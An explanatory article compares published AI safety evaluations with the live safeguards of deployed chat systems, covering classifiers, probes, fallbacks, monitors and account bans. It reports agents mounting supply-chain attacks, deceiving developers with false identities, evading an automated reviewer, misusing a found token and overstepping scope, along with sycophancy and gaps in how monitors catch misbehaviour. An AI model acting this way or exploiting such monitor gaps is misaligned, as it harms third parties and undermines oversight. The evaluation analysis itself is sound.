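# Published AI safety evaluations and the safety controls of deployed systems

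## What are published evaluations, and what are operational safety controls?

A published evaluation is a safety or capability test whose results a developer or outside tester makes public. Most of these results appear in a system card, a document that companies like OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude) release with a new language model. An operational control is a safeguard that acts while people use the product, such as a filter that blocks an answer, a rule that sends a risky question to a weaker model, or a team that closes abusive accounts.

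The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Nearly all the controls are outside the weights, so companies can and routinely do change how their products behave without retraining the model.

### From model cards to system cards

Model cards are older than the chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), released as a preprint in October 2018 and formally published in 2019. They wanted developers to report performance in a standard form, broken down by demographic group, so that buyers and regulators could compare models. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the form's nine headings, which cover the model's details, its purpose, the groups and conditions that might affect its performance, the measures chosen, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical concerns,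 and advice on use. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), the whole card should run to a page or two. Mitchell and colleagues gave two examples, both for small single-purpose programs, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores comments for toxicity.

System cards followed from about 2022. OpenAI wrote early ones for its image generator DALL·E 2 and, in 2023, for GPT-4. The name changed because a system card also describes the filters and usage rules around the model. The cards have since grown much longer. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5 card has forty pages and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 card has more than two hundred. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that a later Anthropic card has 319 pages and said he skipped parts of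 it.

Developers now also edit the cards after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and its change log had six entries by the end of the month. One corrects health scores that came from a misconfigured test. Another adds an appendix on a new product, a set of always-on agents that run on the same model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda and monthly updates beside the full cards.

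### One request, step by step

Suppose a hobbyist pastes a compiled program (the machine-readable form, without its source code) into a chat assistant and asks the assistant to find its security holes. Both defenders and attackers make requests like this, so it involves most of the controls. The steps below combine what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their own systems, and no single product follows exactly these steps in this order.

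The provider knows something about the account before any text reaches the model. The help pages under Anthropic's *Safeguards* cover identity verification, age assurance and a Cyber Verification Program for security work. Account status can affect which safeguards apply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. OpenAI likewise sets stricter limits for users it believes to be under 18. These are all eligibility rules, which each company can change at any time.

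The provider then puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's message. When Anthropic tested the new model on claude.ai, its consumer site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. A provider can change this layer by editing the text, even during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that adds further instructions when a user seems to be trying to generate spam or malware.

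A classifier, a smaller automated model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not, is meant to detect that attempt. The standard arrangement uses one classifier for the question and another for the answer. Anthropic has moved away from it because an answer can look harmless until it is read alongside the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that reads both together. In tests with human attackers, it cut successful jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) by more than half, but it also increased the computation required by 50%.

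To save compute, Anthropic split the screening into two stages. A probe, which is a very light calculation on the numbers the model produces internally as it processes text, screens all traffic, and only the exchanges it flags go on to the classifier that needs more compute. Because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the probe can flag harmless exchanges fairly often without annoying users. OpenAI similarly uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A "safety reasoner", a model specially trained for the task, then sorts the response into a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. Either company can retrain these parts, or change the score at which they act, without changing the main model. Changing the main model while keeping the same classifiers is harder, because OpenAI trains the ones that read internal activations separately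 for each model and has to train them again when the weights change.

The classifier should flag the hobbyist's request. Fable 5.1's filters allow a search for flaws in source code but block the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. On most interfaces, a routing rule then sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This substitution is called a fallback. Anthropic reasons that the fallback makes Fable 5.1 almost exactly as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, and it publishes no separate cyber capability results for Fable. The choice of fallback model, or of refusing outright, is also part of the configuration. After releasing the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched one safeguard to a fallback and updated the card to match.

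The main model answers whatever gets through. The weights do matter at this layer, since developers train models to refuse certain requests. But OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can turn on for accounts it rates as higher risk, so the same weights can produce an answer for one customer and a refusal for another. Abraham and Bucknall list other things a provider can change without changing the weights, including the tools a model can use, the documents it can retrieve and the amount of computing it may spend on a request.

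Other checks run while the model is answering. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI can pause the text mid-stream when the model's internal activations look suspicious, and a separate check then either blocks the rest or lets it continue. Another monitor checks agents, which are models that act through tools, for actions the user didn't request. It runs while the agent works, and OpenAI concedes that harm can occur before it intervenes. Its coverage varies by product, and OpenAI does not run it at all on Chat Completions, one of its developer interfaces.

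Some misuse only becomes visible later, across many conversations. Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries for account-level patterns. This requires stored conversations, and Mowshowitz reports that customers must accept thirty days of data retention to use Fable. The company can upgrade the reviewing model whenever it chooses. Anthropic says it moved its main offline monitoring pipeline, which it relies on to catch misbehaviour by its own models, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8.

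The last step is action against the account. OpenAI's options range from extra monitoring, through a more restrictive blocking configuration, to a ban. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts between July and December 2024, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans. That is about one appeal for every thirty bans, with one appeal in twenty-four succeeding. These numbers don't give an error rate, because somebody running fake accounts in bulk has little reason to appeal, and a wrongly banned customer may go elsewhere. The rules behind the bans also change. An older Anthropic statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, refers to thresholds "that we continually refine".

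### How to score a control

A classifier typically produces a score, and the threshold is the score above which the system acts. With a threshold of 0.8, a request that scores 0.85 triggers a block and one that scores 0.75 passes. Three measures describe how well this works:

- Recall is the share of truly harmful requests that the control catches. If it catches 950 out of 1,000, recall is 95%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. Five wrong flags in 1,000 harmless requests make 0.5%.
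- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are truly harmful. If 100 flags include 16 harmful requests, precision is 16%.

An invented example shows how they pull against each other. Take a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and try two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught (of 1,000) | 950 | 800 |
| Harmless requests flagged (of 999,000) | 4,995 | about 500 |
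| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Precision | 16% | 62% |

Raising the threshold, which requires no retraining, spares about 4,500 innocent users but lets another 150 harmful requests through. Precision also depends heavily on how common harmful requests are, so a precision figure means little without the mix of requests it was measured on. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the 0.8 classifier makes 950 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, for a precision above 99%. On the million requests, its precision is 16%.

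The measures also depend on the company's policy about what to block. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". The hobbyist may have innocent reasons for examining a compiled program, and Anthropic accepts that such people exist, but its filters block the request on purpose. The hobbyist would consider this a mistake, but under Anthropic's definition it would not count towards the false positive rate. If the company changes its policy, the rate can change even if the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

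Two further terms identify what was under test. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a stable public name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time, such as gpt-5. Abraham and Bucknall traced the alias deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates under one name by May 2025, as Simon Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, pointed out on his blog. (Anthropic's cards also use "snapshot" for versions saved partway through training, which customers may never get to use.)

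### Before release, on stored data, and live

Developers get their numbers in different settings, and each setting hides something.

Tests before release allow the most control. Anthropic put its two-stage classifier system through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. They made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. This is decent evidence that the system was hard for those testers to break at the time, but it can't cover techniques that nobody had tried yet.

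A company can also run tests on stored data, such as logged conversations, both before and after release. These tests are called offline because no user is waiting for the result. To see how often Fable 5.1's filters interfere with defensive security work, Anthropic sampled traffic from two earlier models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many the new filters would block. The rate was well below Fable 5's but above Claude Opus 5's. Real traffic is more realistic than invented prompts, but this sample came from people using other models, and the automated grader that labelled it makes errors. Companies also update stored tests. On 22 September, less than three weeks after launching Astra, OpenAI added scores for it from updated versions of several alignment tests. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later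 versions of those models and may differ from the values it published at launch.

Online evaluation measures the system on live traffic. Over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Anthropic found that the two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Nobody labels live traffic by hand at that scale, so "harmless" is partly an assumption. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the same system, describes the older 0.38% as a refusal rate on production traffic. The two descriptions mean almost the same thing if nearly all traffic is harmless. Recall is harder to measure, because a harmful request that slips past every control leaves no flag to count. Companies therefore estimate recall on labelled test sets. Fable 5.1's classifiers flag essentially everything in Anthropic's set, but this result only measures their performance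 on that set.

Live use can also expose problems that earlier tests missed. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later and published an account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The withdrawal was a correction, as is much of the safety work done after release. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page says that the company regularly updates its detection methods, including classifiers, as it learns how people use its models. A published test result describes one configuration on one date, but the controls have to work every day, so the company keeps changing them. Some of these changes come with a public notice. Others are what Abraham and Bucknall call silent updates, changes in behaviour that the provider does not publicly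 tie to a named version and date. The central question is how well a result from release day still describes the system in use months later, and whether anyone outside the company can check.

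## How much of the deployed system does a published evaluation test?

OpenAI ran most of the safety tests in its GPT-6 Astra card on the model alone, without the classifiers and monitors that surround it in use. OpenAI states this test by test, and explains that it wants the model's own behaviour to be acceptable before any filter helps. Some tests include one control, and a few include most of the system. The card has no overview of which is which, so readers have to collect the conditions from notes spread through a very long document. These are the main ones:

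| Test | Controls in place |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests | None outside the model |
| Jailbreaks, single prompts and longer conversations | None outside the model |
| Respecting access restrictions | None outside the model |
| Self-harm and violence, where intent emerges gradually | With and without "safety context" |
| Unintended actions in workplace software | With and without the confirmation policy |
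| Users under 18 | Under-18 protections on |
| Misuse monitor | The monitor itself, on labelled examples |
| Red-teaming for biology and cyber jailbreaks | Model and safeguards together |

The jailbreak scores are model results that a reader could easily mistake for system results. On a fixed set of attack prompts, Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology attacks and 91.5% of the cyber attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8% and 59.0%. Getting dangerous biology help from GPT-5.6 Sol was harder than the 5.8% refusal rate implies, because OpenAI had attacker programs write these prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, and customers also faced classifiers that the test left out. The comparison probably also favors Astra slightly, because half the prompts came from attackers that had helped to train it. The other half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's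 training.

Safety context is a control that combines warning signs from several conversations, so that the system can react to a pattern no single message reveals. OpenAI ran the same difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with and without this control. The under-18 tests always had the age protections on, so their results can't show how much the protections add to what the model does on its own.

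The workplace tests measure agents with and without a safety control. OpenAI put agents into simulated email, sales and project software, with ambiguous instructions and plenty of opportunities to do damage. It then repeated the tests with the confirmation policy, the default instructions that tell an agent when to stop and get the user's approval. With the policy, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. A company therefore can't measure a control's benefit on one model and assume that it carries over to a new one.

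Red-teaming came closest to testing the full product. OpenAI's automated attackers worked on the model and its safeguards together, using the equivalent of at least 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. Four private firms also attacked the system, with feedback about which stage had blocked them, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the system to help with exploits. OpenAI then added mitigations, so the system it released differed somewhat from the one it had attacked. These results are useful, but they show only whether attackers found jailbreaks, not how often attacks succeed.

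SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, reported that a version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. On OpenAI's biology test, which covered only the model, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 on severe requests and 0.970 on dual-use ones, which have both harmful and legitimate purposes. The version with safeguards scored lower, most likely because SecureBio used different prompts and a different standard for which requests should be refused. This makes it hard to treat either number as the definitive refusal rate.

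### Hard test sets and changing tests

OpenAI warns that its failure rates for harmful requests, under-18 tests, mental health conversations and factual errors don't represent ordinary traffic. It built several of these test sets from cases in which its models were doing badly. A model that fails 5% of such a set presumably fails at a far lower rate in normal conversations, but nobody can calculate that rate from the system card. They would need to know what share of real traffic resembles the test set and how OpenAI sampled the hard cases.

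Comparing scores across cards is also risky. OpenAI says that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from earlier cards with new ones. One test in the Astra card measures how often an agent tries to get around an automated reviewer's refusal to permit an action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs in the original card and in 7.3% in an appendix added nineteen days later, after OpenAI had slightly updated the test. A reader who found those figures in two separate cards could easily conclude that the model had become worse.

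### A card that tests the whole stack

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) instead reports how often a bad picture would get past all the filters. One layer checks the written request, and another checks any picture the user supplies and then the finished image. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to break its rules and had the generator produce images from them. An automated grader judged the images by a consensus of ten verdicts, and OpenAI counted how many of the bad ones each layer would have caught. It ran this test on the standard mode and on a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before drawing.

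| | Standard | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Recall of the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall of the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Recall of both together | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Safe output overall | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The last row follows from a short calculation:

*harm that reaches the user = harm the model produces × share the controls miss*

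In standard mode, 22.0% of generated images are bad and the filters miss 3.9% of those, so about 0.9% of all images are bad and get through. In thinking mode, 6.7% are bad and the filters miss 12.5% of those, so about 0.8% get through. The two modes are almost equal overall, but someone who saw only the filters' recall would think thinking mode much less safe, and someone who saw only the generator's results would think it much safer.

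The combined figure is also hard to derive from the figures for the separate layers. If the two layers in standard mode missed images independently, about 20 of the 685 bad images would get past both. In fact 27 did, because an image that got past one layer was more likely to get past the other. The difference is modest here but could be larger for attacks that exploit a weakness the layers share.

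This is the better way to report a safety result, but the card doesn't say how often the filter blocks harmless images, so a filter that stopped half of all legitimate requests would look just as good in the table. The card also relies on the grader to identify bad images, so any violation the grader missed is counted as safe.

### Before and after mitigations

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should always publish evaluation results from both before and after they apply mitigations (safety measures). Governments can use the first set to judge how much harm a model could do if somebody bypasses its safeguards or steals its weights, and the second to judge whether the safeguards work. A model with good results after mitigations may be well protected, or it may not be capable enough to be dangerous, in which case the same safeguards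 could fail on a more capable successor.

FAR.AI tested both knowledge and compliance with dangerous requests in four models that are now old. It had no access to versions without mitigations, so it measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to avoid the filters, then rewrote them as realistic dangerous requests to measure compliance. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but scored only 45% on knowledge. Both tests were needed to distinguish these three models, because o1 was similar to Gemini in compliance and to GPT-4o in knowledge. FAR.AI acknowledges that its risk cut-offs are arbitrary, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

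The Astra card has an example of a mitigation affecting a capability test. On a set of questions about hands-on biology, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. Many of the answers marked wrong were refusals. When OpenAI counted every refusal or partial answer as a success, the score rose to 90.00%. The adjusted score is an upper estimate, but the original score may understate the model's capability because of its refusal training.

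Current products have at least three stages, so a before-and-after comparison is also too simple. The first is a helpful-only model, which has little or no refusal training. OpenAI used one for its most serious biology tests. The second is the released model, which has that training but no outside controls. Most of the card's safety scores come from this stage. The third is the system people use. OpenAI publishes results from all three, but mostly from different tests, so a reader can rarely see how much each stage adds.

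How much an evaluation covers also depends on the settings it tests, because current models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the card for a refresh of ChatGPT's models, reports safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting and capability tests at the highest. Each choice is reasonable by itself, since the lowest setting covers the vast majority of use and the highest shows what the model can do at its limit. But the most worrying user is an attacker who has the model's full capability at the highest setting, and the safety tests didn't measure how safe the model is there.

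That August card also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the model it replaced on disallowed sexual content, but OpenAI says an additional system-level mitigation keeps graphic material from reaching users. This may well be true, but the published score comes from the model without that mitigation, so readers have only OpenAI's word that it works.

### When a result without safeguards is a safe minimum

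One reasonable defence of testing the model alone is that controls remove harmful output, so the complete system should be at least as safe as the model inside it. The published score is then a lower bound on the system's safety. OpenAI relies on similar reasoning when it says that its jailbreak tests measure one layer and that production classifiers make jailbreaks much harder. The formula from the images test supports the argument, since the share of harmful output that the controls miss can't be more than 100%.

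When harm is judged one answer at a time, a test of the model without its safety controls mostly works as an upper bound on the deployed system's harmful answers. If the served model and its settings match the tested ones, and the controls can only block, adding controls can't increase the number of harmful answers to the same prompts. The result also stays valid longer than a score for the whole system, because a company can change a classifier's threshold without affecting it, as long as the model's weights and settings stay the same. The bound covers only the prompts in the test. A refusal rate of 91.5% on a fixed set of cyber attacks gives no guarantee against an attacker who invents a new one or tries fifty times.

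A published score can't be treated as a minimum for the deployed system when users get something other than the tested model. In August, OpenAI served a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chats while serving July's version in ChatGPT Work and its coding agent, Codex, so a score for one version isn't a minimum for the other. Fallbacks create the same problem for individual requests. When Anthropic's filters send a question from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, Fable's refusal score doesn't apply to the answer. Access programmes make an even bigger difference. Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's tasks that involve writing a proof-of-concept exploit under ordinary access, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a tier for vetted security defenders. OpenAI intends this difference, but a refusal rate measured under ordinary access can't serve as a minimum for Daybreak customers.

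Controls also introduce errors. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguarded version allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that drop may come from the model, since OpenAI's model-only test also found slightly more needless refusals. In the workplace tests, the confirmation policy reduced Astra's bad outcomes overall, but data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and service disruptions from zero to 0.3%. Changes that small may be noise, and OpenAI gives no margins of error for them. But a confirmation policy is a set of instructions to the model, so it can change what the model does in ways that a filter at the end of the process can't. We therefore can't fully assume that it only reduces harm.

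The argument fails most seriously for long or agentic use, where no single answer need be harmful. OpenAI's threat model includes a user who combines individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools into an attack. A test that scores one response at a time would pass every step. Even without an attacker, a model can become more likely to exceed its limits as it works for longer. OpenAI gave dots, its always-on agents, a first task, several related tasks and then a final one, and the limits on what they could do often changed along the way. Moderate violations of those limits appeared in 8.6% of samples with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI found no severe violations in this test, but a low rate in a short evaluation can't serve as an upper bound for an agent that works for weeks.

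### AISI's test of Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Astra as an agent before the release. It gave Astra a hard security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The institute wanted to know whether Astra would leave the exercise and mount a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. Other language models simulated all the tool responses, so Astra couldn't harm anything real.

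According to the summary in OpenAI's card, Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. In some runs, Astra contributed malicious code to an open-source project outside the exercise, or invented false identities to deceive its developers. The institute (AISI) said in its own post of 28 September that Astra does this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

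Neither figure measures how often a customer's agent will attack a stranger's software, because most customers' tasks are very different from this scenario and OpenAI monitors Astra live for misaligned actions. OpenAI also doesn't specify in its summary whether its cyber classifiers were on during the test, so readers can't tell whether the 12% describes the model alone or the model with some of its controls. The fall from 60 to 2 is easier to interpret because only the wording of the instructions changed. A published rate for an agent therefore depends heavily on text that the customer or provider can rewrite at any time.

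One objection is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and might behave better if it believed the targets were real. AISI accepts that this would weaken the evidence, and is running further experiments. However, AISI also ran another security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that AISI had disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers to measure its underlying capability. These were different models in a different exercise, so the results don't establish what Astra would do, but they show that this kind of behaviour can happen outside a simulation.

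### How well tests before release predicted behaviour in use

The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 is the best-known case of evaluations failing to predict how a deployed model would behave. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update in live comparisons seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the launch tested for sycophancy, so OpenAI had no measurement to support their concern. It released the update because of the positive signals, a decision it later called wrong. Before withdrawing the update, it edited the system prompt to limit the damage.

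Adding the production classifiers to those tests would probably not have helped, because filters for dangerous content aren't designed to detect flattery, and OpenAI had no measurement that was. The user trial was misleading because people tend to enjoy flattery, at least for a while, and one of the update's new training signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Even a test on real users in the real product can give the wrong result if it measures whether they are pleased.

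OpenAI had similarly conflicting evidence in August 2026. In simulated conversations, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm than the model it replaced, by a statistically significant margin, but online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the disparity. This decision was more defensible than the one in 2025 because the online experiments measured undesirable responses, not only user satisfaction. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of traffic, so a limited trial can miss a change in how the model handles them.

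For Astra, OpenAI tried to forecast behaviour directly. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one. Both models ran with the production software and system prompt, while another model simulated their tools' responses. A monitor then graded each result from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

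Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received a level 4. With these counts, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The measurement also seems fairly stable. In a later run on 50,319 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 0.131%, though the two sets of tasks may overlap. In one flagged case, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. These tasks are a much better basis for a forecast than invented prompts, because they are real and nobody selected them for difficulty.

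OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary it published at launch, mentions the halving but omits the limits described in the full card. OpenAI's employees are not typical customers, and the company treats the result mainly as a signal about internal use. The simulation was also imperfect. When a judge model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect simulation. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning had mentioned a possible test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

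The grading has a weakness that may matter more. OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and elsewhere in the card it reports that Astra's reasoning is shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to less evidence in the reasoning rather than better behavior. Each simulation also covered only one new turn, so it couldn't show what a small overreach led to in later turns. Comparing the forecast with the flag rate from Astra's actual use inside OpenAI would test it, but the card gives only the simulated rate.

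## How are safeguards monitored and adjusted in routine operation?

Once a model is in use, its developer can watch real requests and change the controls in response. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, a post about stricter safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, describes continuing work to make jailbreaks harder, detect the ones that succeed, and improve the defences. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policies, has preserved a clause listing the sources for Anthropic's regular classifier updates, including monitoring, incidents and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar routine of reproducing reported jailbreaks, mitigating them and retesting. The steps below combine what the two companies publish, and a given change may skip some of them.

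### From a warning to a diagnosis

The cycle starts with evidence that a control may be making mistakes. It can come from several places:

- Flags. The company counts how often each control acts. A sudden rise can come from an attack, but also from a harmless new use or a faulty classifier.
- Appeals and complaints. These mostly expose harmless work that a control blocked.
- Reported jailbreaks. Staff, paid testers and outside researchers report harmful requests that got through.
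- Sampled review. Reviewers or a stronger model look again at a selection of conversations, which can include ones that no control flagged.

Companies notice overblocking more easily than missed harm, because a security engineer whose work is interrupted can complain, while someone who gets help with an attack has every reason not to report it. Companies therefore depend heavily on people they pay or invite to attack the system. AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds before launch. In every round, often within hours, it found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, meaning attacks that work across many prohibited requests without a redesign.

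Staff then have to find out which layer failed. OpenAI's automated attackers found one universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol and tried it on CyberGym, a benchmark of security tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak reduced the model's capability by practically nothing. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. The outer controls were therefore stopping most of the attack, but some of it still got past them. After further mitigations, this attack's success rate fell to zero.

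When diagnosing a problem, the company also has to distinguish classifier errors from bad rules. If its policy allows a question that the classifier blocked, a new threshold or better training examples may fix the error. If the policy forbids the question, a more accurate classifier would only block it more reliably, so the company has to decide whether to change the policy.

### How fast each part can change

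A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, so changing its policy means relabelling examples and retraining it. OpenAI's safety reasoner instead takes the written policy as input each time it classifies a conversation, so staff can edit the policy without retraining the model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced a public version of this tool, the company can update a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. However, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than the reasoner.

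Developers can change the main model's instructions just as easily. OpenAI puts its confirmation policy in the system message partly so that it can update the policy quickly when a problem appears. Before launching its dots agents, OpenAI had testers try to trick them into leaking data. The testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and in when they asked for approval. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policy and repeated selected tests, without having to train a new model.

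Public documents contain few turnaround times and little information about internal paperwork. The speeds and records described below are therefore estimates based on how such software usually works.

| Change | Likely speed | Record it would normally leave inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Minutes to hours | New value in a configuration history, with date and author |
| Written rules | Hours to days | Old and new text, with any approval |
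| Classifier training data | Days to weeks | New dataset, classifier version and test results |
| Routing or fallback | Minutes to hours | Configuration change, and logs of which model answered |
| Account action | Seconds if automatic, days with manual review | Case file with flags, decision and any appeal |
| Main model | Weeks or longer | New snapshot and a full set of evaluations |

The fastest changes to safeguards tend to be the least documented. Retraining a classifier, as Anthropic did when it rewrote Fable 5's biology classifier, produces a new file that somebody has to test and install. Changing a threshold can mean editing a single number, and unless the company stores its reasons and test results with the change, nobody may be able to explain it a year later.

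Companies write longer internal documents at certain points. OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report before a launch and publishes a summary without the details that could help attackers. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a standing heading for changes to its mitigations since the previous report. These documents can record the important changes, but a threshold may change many times between reports.

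### Testing and releasing a change

A regression test repeats old tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and tried systematic variations on them, and none succeeded on its benchmark. This is good evidence about known attacks but weaker evidence about new ones. Although OpenAI had worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported in GPT-5.6, AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

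Tests of a safeguard should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. OpenAI used both to evaluate Auto-review, in which a second model approves or denies an agent's riskier commands. OpenAI took sessions from its employees' dots and edited them so that an action became forbidden, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user had allowed it. It made 30 such cases in each of six categories and measured how many the reviewer rejected. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to measure how often the reviewer denied ordinary work. Running both tests on each version of the reviewer's instructions shows whether a version that catches more bad actions is more accurate or just denies more requests.

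Safeguards also need retesting when a developer uses them in another product. OpenAI compared its misuse safeguards in dots and Codex. The safeguards blocked 92% of exploit-development and red-teaming requests in both products. They blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in dots and 85% in Codex.

A cautious company can then release the change in stages. It can first run the new version in an observation-only mode, where the control records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a progress report from just before the launch, mentions using this mode in one of its tests of agents. Next, the company can release the new version to a small share of users before everyone else. OpenAI has described this kind of staging mainly for models. Its own staff got Astra under restrictions before it became more widely available to them as a coding agent, and a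 small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first. After the release, monitoring resumes with the new settings, and OpenAI runs a 24-hour response programme for newly reported jailbreaks.

### Cheap filters first, people last

Running a strong model over every conversation takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches up to 2025, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. Tiered monitoring reduces the computation needed by putting a lightweight filter in front of a stronger model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's design cuts computation more than fortyfold compared with running its earlier exchange classifier on all traffic.

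Suppose, for illustration, that the first filter flags 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and that the stronger model flags 96% of the harmful requests it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. Together they catch about 95% of harmful requests (0.99 × 0.96) and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless ones (0.05 × 0.10). If the system receives ten million requests a day, almost all of them harmless, the stronger model reads about 500,000 and flags about 50,000.

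The first filter limits the whole system's recall, because a harmful request that it misses never reaches the stronger model. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers with high recall at this stage. The filters also vary within a model family. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra have classifiers that read the model's internal activations, while the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna uses the older kind.

Human reviewers can't carefully read 50,000 flagged requests a day, so they mostly get involved after a pattern has built up. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a defined risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a manual one, so the choice of threshold also determines how much work reaches human reviewers.

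### Monitoring agents as they work

OpenAI has a live monitor for unrequested agent actions, which it extended to customers with Astra. The monitor reads the conversation, the agent's actions and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). It might flag an agent that sends private data without permission or makes destructive changes nobody requested.

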